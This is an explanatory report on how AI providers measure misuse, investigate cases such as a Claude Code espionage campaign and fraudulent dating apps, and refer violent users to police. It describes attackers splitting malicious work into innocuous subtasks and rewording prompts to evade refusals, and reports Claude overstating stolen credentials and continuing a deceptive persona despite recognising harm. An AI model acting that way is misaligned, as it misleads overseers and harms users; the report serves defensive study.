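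*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures that come closer to measuring misuse. To predict how often a new model would break the rules, OpenAI researchers had it answer old ChatGPT conversations before its release. They later checked their predictions against real use, with GPT-5 Thinking grading ChatGPT's replies from four periods between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives the number of rule-breaking replies per 100,000.

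| Content of the reply | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
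| Support for extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

These figures count the replies in which the model helped with misuse, not users' attempts to get help. If 1,000 people asked for help with a fraud and the model refused 990 of them, only 10 replies would count. The fall in help with non-violent wrongdoing could therefore mean that fewer people asked or that the newer models refused more often. The rates also often changed more from week to week under the same model than they did between models.

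### Correcting for the detector's errors

All these estimates come from detectors that make mistakes. The bottom half of the precision formula in the first section gives the flagged share for any base rate, recall and false positive rate. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, and solving for the base rate (the true share) gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

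Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade text.

Suppose a detector flags 0.20% of conversations and has a recall of 80%. The estimate then depends heavily on its specificity:

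| Specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% |
| 99.95% | 0.19% |
| 99.9% | 0.125% |
| 99.8% | 0% |
| 99.7% | −0.13% |

At a specificity of 99.8%, false positives alone would account for every flag. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible, whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false positive rate. With a specificity of 99.9%, halving recall to 40% would double the estimate to 0.25%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for a detector with low recall.

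Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelled data. If a provider checked 10,000 harmless conversations and the detector wrongly flagged 10, its measured specificity would be 99.9%. But the true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which would put the estimated share of misuse from 0.19% down to 0.02%.

Measuring precision directly, by having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations, is usually easier. The true share is then the flagged share times precision, divided by recall, which the provider still needs to know. In the example, a precision of 50% gives 0.20% × 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.125% again.

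No correction can help if a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a monitor of AI agents that handle transactions. The monitor had found only about a fifth of the known kinds of problem, and it flagged nothing in one batch. If there were no false positives, the formula would estimate the true share in that batch as zero, whatever the monitor's recall.

OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates might change significantly. It did not publish the detector's error rates alongside the estimates. Suppose the 0.15% for suicidal planning is the share of users flagged, uncorrected for errors. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users and caught 80% of real cases, the true share would be about 0.06%. If it flagged no one wrongly and caught 40% of real cases, the true share would be about 0.38%.

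The ChatGPT figures from Williams and colleagues are even more sensitive to grader error. They haven't been corrected for such errors, although OpenAI had validated its graders earlier. If the grader wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless replies as sexual content involving minors, those mistakes would account for 10 of the 12.3 cases per 100,000 under GPT-5.4.

False positives distort estimates much less when a problem is common. Around New Year 2026, users of xAI's Grok chatbot made millions of images that appeared publicly on X, so outsiders could count them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used AI to help analyse 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised, or about 3 million when scaled up to 4.6 million images. If its method had a false positive rate of 5% and a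 recall of 90%, the corrected share would be about 71%, not far from the original. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million, counting only images of women. heise online's *Analyses* reports both figures as a range, but much of the gap may come from what each organisation counted.

### Misuse that these studies miss

Studies of live traffic are good at finding both common and unexpected patterns, but they can easily miss a single offender. K-means puts every conversation in some cluster, so one request about poisoning a relative might end up among hundreds of ordinary chemistry questions. A random sample may not include the request at all. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A study of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

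The summariser may also fail to recognise slang, or a harmful project that someone has split between several companies' models. Studying known offenders avoids some of these problems but can't show how common offenders are. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

Most published studies also leave out a large part of the traffic. Anthropic's research with outside groups excluded business plans and the API, where an automated fraud operation would probably run. Anthropic's safety investigations include some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention. Williams and colleagues excluded the API too, along with conversations that had files attached and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded Temporary Chats, which any ChatGPT user can turn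 on before making a request they want to keep private.

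## Case reports from providers' threat investigators

Providers employ investigators to look into suspected state hacking, propaganda and organised fraud, and some providers publish the findings. A published case covers one group's activity over weeks or months, often across many accounts, so it can include details missing from a sample of traffic, such as whom the group worked for and what it did with the model's answers.

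### From a lead to a ban

Some investigations start with a classifier. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), staff investigated further even though the block had worked, partly because the research was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

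Other leads come from outsiders. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. After OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on ChatGPT, Anthropic found someone using Claude to write fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

One account seldom shows a whole operation, so investigators look for other accounts that share an email address, payment method, network, schedule or text. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account this way. The sites shared hosting, their owner had registered them within ten weeks, and on one day they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the link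 was an email address that someone had used to open a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages.

Anthropic found that two Chinese surveillance operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. On its own, this would be poor evidence of a link between them, because many unrelated customers can share an exit point.

Investigators also check their conclusions against evidence from outside the platform. OpenAI compared one group of Korean-language accounts with a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions and found that the two overlapped. In propaganda cases, Anthropic relies on public sources and data from other platforms to learn what happened to the text after Claude generated it.

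The provider then bans the accounts, adjusts its monitors and may warn victims or the authorities. It can also send other companies indicators, such as web domains and internet addresses, that help them recognise the same group. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers exploitable flaws in safeguards, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes it as limited to national security and public safety, and found it unclear how the companies use it in practice. Ordinary scams probably fall outside the agreement, but companies share information about them anyway.

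A ban may not keep someone out. The operator of the biology platform regained access to Claude within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

### Espionage through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

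The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave these to separate instances of Claude, and combined the results. Each task looked legitimate on its own, as in the controlled tests of spread-out attacks described earlier. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

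The group's prompts had a plausible explanation, but its account behaviour led to its detection. Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Anthropic has not said which monitor flagged the activity, or whether that monitor compared sessions. After the detection, investigators spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they found them.

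Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, and that record was unreliable. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so an investigator who trusted its reports would have counted break-ins that never happened. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams, whose later work Anthropic could not see unless they used Claude too. Anthropic did not publish a start date, so readers cannot work out how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed.

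### A think tank promoted from Russia

The International Burke Institute presented itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that were promoting the institute on social media.

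OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces the case to an investigation of AI-generated social media posts. The lead therefore came from the output, but OpenAI does not say whether its staff first noticed the posts on ChatGPT or on the social networks. The prompts revealed much more than the posts did, because the operators wrote in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the author was Russian.

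Most of the evidence about the institute came from outside ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. A program translating from one of those languages could easily make that mistake, but an English or German author would be very unlikely to.

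The campaign's posts typically had few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads. The scale has six categories, starting with Category One for operations that stay within one community on one platform.

OpenAI's models had not written the website's articles, so monitoring ChatGPT traffic could not have revealed the copying. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences. It could not determine how these people were connected to the operators in Russia, or whether they knew about the operators.

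In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts behind a false research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and seldom to produce propaganda. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) notes that the centre's local employees apparently did their research in good faith. Internal reports like these reveal much about an operation's aims, but they are poor evidence of its success because people reporting to a superior have reason to exaggerate.

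### Dating apps run by Claude

A Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps with Claude's help and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles users saw were Claude. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these invented people, who exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, an average of up to 94 per user.

Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more. The studio also hired real people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls, so that a suspicious user could see a human face. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to tap, and an image model produced profile pictures. Anthropic told the other AI companies about the scheme, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps hid some of their features during app store reviews.

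No single exchange contained the fraud, and the studio's standing instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, whose users know they are talking to a machine. The difference was in the advertising, which Claude's monitors do not check. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

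Anthropic does not say what first prompted the investigation. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese networks that resell access to Claude, and the company says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. Those checks look at how customers obtain access, so Anthropic could have closed the accounts without discovering the fraud. To understand the scheme, investigators also had to examine the studio's development work and the apps themselves. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost, and it could not see the payments, which went through outside processors.

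### What the reports disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI describe methods in detail but are less consistent about the facts that would help readers compare cases.

| Report | Accounts banned | How the company found the case | Reach or harm | Confidence about who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025, espionage | No number | Sustained activity | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions | Stated as fact |
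| OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), two groups | No number | Not stated | Little engagement | "Likely" from China |
| OpenAI, August 2026, think tank | No number | AI-generated posts | Low Category Three | "Very likely" from Russia |
| Anthropic, September 2026, many cases | Given for some, such as 16 in one Iranian case | Varies, often only "internal investigations" | Victims or Breakout category in many cases | Low, medium or high in some cases |

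The September report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and dates many of the cases to a month or a season. Two of its nine influence cases began with a tip from a named outsider. For the other seven, Anthropic mentions only its own detections or investigations, so readers cannot tell whether the classifiers work well or whether a few experienced investigators found most of the cases.

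The reports also differ in how much outsiders can check. Anthropic's espionage report contains no indicators and does not explain how the company connected the group to the Chinese state. By September 2026 Anthropic was calling the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored. Many cases in the newer report include domains, internet addresses or archived posts, which other investigators can compare with their own records.

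Google also draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Evidence from a victim's computers can reveal an attack that involved another company's model, or a model running on the attacker's own machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines these investigations with evidence from Gemini and the group's own research. Google said the findings included its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way of using a software flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google said its discovery "may have" prevented this.

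Microsoft's investigators also study attacks from the victims' side. In July 2026 they described CaptiveCrunch, their name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group that was using the same method through hotel wifi and using Claude to help run the wider operation, so it could add to Microsoft's report an account of how the group had organised its work.

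### What a collection of cases can show

Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, so their number doesn't measure how common misuse is. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. With twice as many investigators, OpenAI might have reached a higher figure even if the amount of misuse were the same.

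The case reports cover only groups that were detected, and these probably differ from the groups that weren't. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in their conversations with Claude. A more careful group would have been harder to identify. Anthropic also observes that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience, but it stopped several of the operations before they had time to build one.

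Companies also have a stake in which cases they publish. OpenAI's June 2026 report covered two groups of accounts, both probably from China. One blamed American data centres for rising electricity prices. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI connected it to a network on X spreading false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that the public was already concerned about data centres and energy prices, and that neither campaign seemed to have attracted much genuine engagement. The report still helped the company by associating some criticism of its industry with a foreign government. Similarly, Anthropic's accusations of copying are against its Chinese competitors.

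Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It says that researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they considered those two models' safeguards weaker. The lack of other cases might mean that the safeguards on Fable and Mythos work, which the Zhipu case supports, or that people who misuse these models are better at hiding it.

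Despite these limits, case reports reveal methods of misuse that a count of banned accounts cannot. For example, other developers can learn from them to look for companion apps whose customers think they are talking to people. Case reports can also show how monitors fail. Claude refused nine of ten obviously malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but was less consistent when he split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. This single case does not measure recall, but it confirms that real attackers use this tactic, which researchers have tested.

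Outsiders can also build on a published case. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a leaked company brochure to describe a surveillance product. Three years later, Anthropic found an account being used to build a system, apparently for the same company, with features that closely matched that product's, which makes both findings more credible.

### Resold access and open models

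According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Resold access hides who the user is, and open models can leave a provider with no traffic to monitor.

Some resellers use stolen API keys, so their requests appear to come from the keys' owners, who also pay for them. One French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. He mixed his requests with the owners' normal traffic, so banning the accounts would have punished the keys' owners.

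Other resellers open accounts under false identities and share them among customers. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated people and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of those people used it to write a grant application for research on poxviruses. A monitor that treated the account as a single user would have combined that person's record with strangers' records.

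The largest networks in Anthropic's report belong to companies accused of illicit distillation, or secretly training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which is enough to stand out. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was harder to spot. Over ten days it passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day if it spread them evenly. Google (2026) has also reported frequent copying attempts by private companies around the world, so Claude is not the only target.

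Moonshot forwarded requests to Anthropic from customers who thought they were using Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could read this request only because Moonshot forwarded it, and no American provider would have known about it if Kimi had answered.

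People who misuse AI can also divide their work between different companies' tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian propaganda group that returned after an earlier ban and used other companies' tools to make videos. OpenAI could read the material the group produced with ChatGPT, but had to look for the finished videos on YouTube and elsewhere.

Open models can put the harmful part of a project beyond an AI provider's control. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write reports on their owners without checking for a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant and ended Claude's part in the engineering, but the finished system runs on local models in the agency's facilities, so the ban did not stop it.

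## Violent conversations and reports to the police

When a user tells a chatbot that he wants to kill someone, the conversation may be the only evidence, whereas investigators who suspect a hacking group can compare its accounts, look at its websites and interview its victims. The company may also have only days to act. It can close the user's account, and it can make a referral, which means giving the police information about the user on its own initiative, without a court order.

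### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, for possible violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later described the next steps in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. OpenAI did not contact the police because staff did not find "credible and imminent planning", which it then required for a referral.

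On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, and it gave that account to the police.

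The automated system flagged the teenager's first account from among those of hundreds of millions of users, and staff reviewed her case about eight months before the attack. A more accurate classifier would therefore have made no difference for that account.

The warning went no further because of the referral rule. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's 2025 description of the rule, which covered "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so reviewers could have applied this rule correctly and still decided against a referral. O'Leary did not describe the conversations, so outsiders can't tell from her letter whether the reviewers misjudged them or the rule was too strict.

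OpenAI also failed to link the two accounts, although it already had a system for recognising people who opened new accounts after being banned for violence. O'Leary did not say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account or what she wrote there, so it may have contained clearer warnings or none at all.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved lives. The police might have visited, found no crime and left. But unlike OpenAI, they could have combined the conversations with whatever else they knew, such as earlier complaints or her access to guns.

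### Looser criteria

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing "several months ago", and had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will identify a risk.

She did not say exactly when the criteria changed. If the new criteria took effect before the shooting, they covered the account, but OpenAI had not applied them to a user it had already banned. A provider that lowers its threshold could search its old bans for cases that now qualify, if it has kept the conversations.

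OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically check the thresholds at which its systems flag violence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*, Canada's justice minister warned that new regulations could follow if the company did not act quickly.

In April 2026, OpenAI published an outline of the revised process. If reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk using "structured criteria", with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. It tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI still requires the risk to be imminent, but has changed what evidence it accepts for that. It did not include the structured criteria in the outline, so readers can't tell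 how likely or how soon an attack has to be before the company calls the police.

OpenAI has treated suicide differently from threats to others. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the 2025 policy was not to automatically report users to the police for talking about harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. ChatGPT directs them to helplines instead. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support.

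### Parents, paused accounts and closed chats

Parents can sometimes do things that the police can't, such as locking up a gun or arranging psychiatric care before anyone has committed a crime. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would notify parents when it bans a teenager for breaking its rules on violence, provided the family had already linked the parent's and teenager's accounts. OpenAI could not have sent such a notice after the Tumbler Ridge ban, because it didn't introduce linked accounts until that autumn.

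A notice could also reach someone the teenager wants to hurt. This might save the parent's life, but it might also start a confrontation.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further measures for users of all ages. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI may also temporarily pause an account after several such chats. The company is working on alerts that would tell parents about these pauses.

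If a provider ended a novelist's chat by mistake, the novelist would lose the conversation and perhaps a few days' access. But ending a dangerous user's chat prevents reviewers from seeing what the user would have written next, and the user may continue with another company's chatbot.

Some of the new limits apply even when a user shows no sign of bad intent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks for anyone, whatever their reason, and will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even when the question looks harmless. With these limits, the provider doesn't have to guess what a user intends, but they also restrict historians and curious teenagers.

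### More than 200 referrals

In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give the countries or agencies involved, the kinds of threat, or how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge. It also did not give a figure for any earlier quarter or the number of users or conversations.

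Without knowing the kinds of threat, readers can't separate a planned school shooting from an angry message about a former boss. They also need an earlier figure to tell whether OpenAI started referring more people after it loosened its criteria. Even then, a rise could result from more violent users, more users overall, a better classifier or a lower threshold.

The missing user count matters less, because a rough figure is enough to show that referrals are rare. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, 200 referrals would be one per 2.5 million users. But this rate does not show how many of the 200 people were dangerous. Attackers are so rare that even a careful process may produce mostly false alarms, and the referral count leaves out any attackers OpenAI missed.

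OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports of two cases, one about a farmer in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalker in Florida. Neither case seems to be among the 200 referrals from the third quarter. Brazil's justice ministry had already passed on the farmer's case by 16 June, and the Florida report is apparently about a man whom deputies arrested in May. The cases are useful evidence about referrals, but they can't show how those 200 turned out.

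OpenAI also counts government requests for data, which are separate from its referrals. *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The counts of referrals and emergency requests cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI now contacts the police about urgent dangers far more often than governments send it emergency requests.

OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports in early 2027, covering July to December 2026. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country.

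### The Brazilian farmer

For almost two months in 2026, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and ending his own life. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The ministry sent it to the state police, who believed he meant to kill the boy by 20 June. They arrested him on 19 June.

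Diniz (2026) reported the case for BBC News Brasil in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*. Two later versions of the BBC's reporting, one in Spanish and one in Ukrainian, give the fullest details. In one message, the farmer wrote that he had offered someone money to kill him and his son, and that the person had refused because the boy was a child. Investigators say he also researched poisons, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get round ChatGPT's safeguards.

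BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope at his property. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said everything OpenAI had told the police proved true when officers arrived. The objects alone do not support so strong a claim, since the bottles' contents were unknown and the police themselves thought the rope might point to suicide. In September investigators were still examining his phone to find out whether he had contacted a hired killer.

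The farmer admitted having the conversations but denied that he meant to harm his son. He left custody on 13 August, after 54 days, because of delays in the investigation. He has to wear an electronic tag and may not contact the boy or the boy's mother. By mid-September he still faced no charges. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone has begun to carry it out, so even proof that he was planning a murder might not be enough to convict him.

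*ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, nonetheless credits the referral with preventing potential harm. The entry is labelled "AI generated". The referral may have saved the boy, but an arrest doesn't establish that.

His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The police confirm this, and in InternetUA's Ukrainian version, *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), Andrade says his team never received the replies. OpenAI did not explain to the BBC why it left them out.

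The chatbot's replies could change the meaning of the user's messages. "I would do it at night" is probably fiction if the chatbot had just asked how the murderer in the user's story would avoid being seen, but alarming if it had just urged the user to call a crisis line. Investigators also can't tell from the prompts alone whether the chatbot first suggested an idea that the user later repeated. The criminal lawyer Maíra Fernandes told the BBC that investigators need the whole correspondence for this reason.

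Some of the farmer's messages are hard to interpret without the replies. In one, he asked where his desire to kill people came from and said he liked watching others suffer. He could have been boasting, or frightened of himself and asking for help.

OpenAI's reviewers can see the surrounding conversation, so they may have had better evidence than they gave the police. Prompts without the model's replies are useful for a quick check on a child's safety, but they are a poor basis for keeping someone in custody for 54 days.

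Leaving out ChatGPT's replies also leaves out any sign that it encouraged the user. OpenAI has an interest in whether ChatGPT is seen to encourage violence. In April 2026, Florida's authorities opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. OpenAI denies that it did, and says ChatGPT gave only publicly available information and did not encourage any crime.

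### Threats made to Claude

Anthropic's policy allows it to disclose a user's information without a legal order if it believes that an emergency may cause imminent physical harm or death and that acting immediately may prevent that harm. Press reports describe two cases from August and September 2026 in which the company contacted the police.

The first involved a threat against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises reporting by the local news site The San Francisco Standard. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Amodei as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. The police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September.

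An Anthropic spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. But more than three days is a long time if the company thought an attack was imminent, and the published account doesn't show when a person first read the message. Most companies would probably call the police about a threat to kill their chief executive, so this case is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats threats against strangers.

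The second case did involve outsiders. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was about to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she wrote that she had got a new gun. Drawing on coverage of the arrest report, Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, reports that Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages and that human reviewers considered them serious enough to report to the police. Deputies arrested her at home before the end of the month.

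She now faces a charge of making written threats, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude like a diary. Even if that is true, the threat could have been real, since people write their plans in diaries. She had allegedly named a target and a weapon, and had written in her first message that she would act at once. Anthropic had much stronger grounds for treating this as an emergency than OpenAI seems to have had in June 2025.

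The police may have good reason to check on someone who writes such things to a chatbot, even if she never meant anyone else to read them. But charging her with a felony for the words themselves treats a private conversation much like a letter sent to the sheriff.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware report of at least three such conversations reaching the police since August. Brinsa mainly complains that Anthropic's policies explain what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or at what threshold.

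### The argument for a duty to warn

The idea of a duty to warn comes from the law on psychotherapy. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request, then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten.

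Patricia Peck, a specialist in digital law, told the BBC that AI companies have a similar duty to act when a conversation points to a particular victim, the means to carry out the threat and an immediate risk. She said the duty is ethical and sometimes also legal. Fernandes, who is more worried about excessive reporting, thought the Brazilian referral was understandable because the possible victim was an identifiable child.

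Peck's conditions resemble the target, means and timing that OpenAI no longer requires. OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece, calls for an even lower standard, under which OpenAI would not wait for a threat to be "imminent and credible". Tumbler Ridge is the main argument for the lower standard. A company that considers someone too dangerous to use its chatbot has some reason to tell the police why, especially if that person can open another account.

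The Florida cyberstalking case provides the best evidence that a referral can help. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. As in Brazil, the logs investigators received contained only the user's messages. A deputy who read them judged that the man was rehearsing and planning rather than venting.

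Here the police also had evidence from outside the chat. The Daily Wire reports that the woman had blocked the man, but he kept sending her explicit messages from disposable numbers, and sent her the name of her gym while she was inside. Nobody can prove that he would have killed her, but she was already the victim of a crime, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring.

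The case also shows how slow the process can be. The man had set himself a deadline at the end of March, but deputies did not arrest him until May, which would have been too late if he had kept to his plan. The reports do not make clear how much of the delay was due to OpenAI.

Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes down to a comparison of harms. Suppose a provider makes a referral only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

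p × s × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the user will attack someone, s is the chance that a report prevents the attack, L is the harm the attack would do, and C is the harm a report does to an innocent user. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful report, and a report prevents one attack in ten, the provider should report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 1%. Of every 100 users just above that threshold, about 99 would be innocent.

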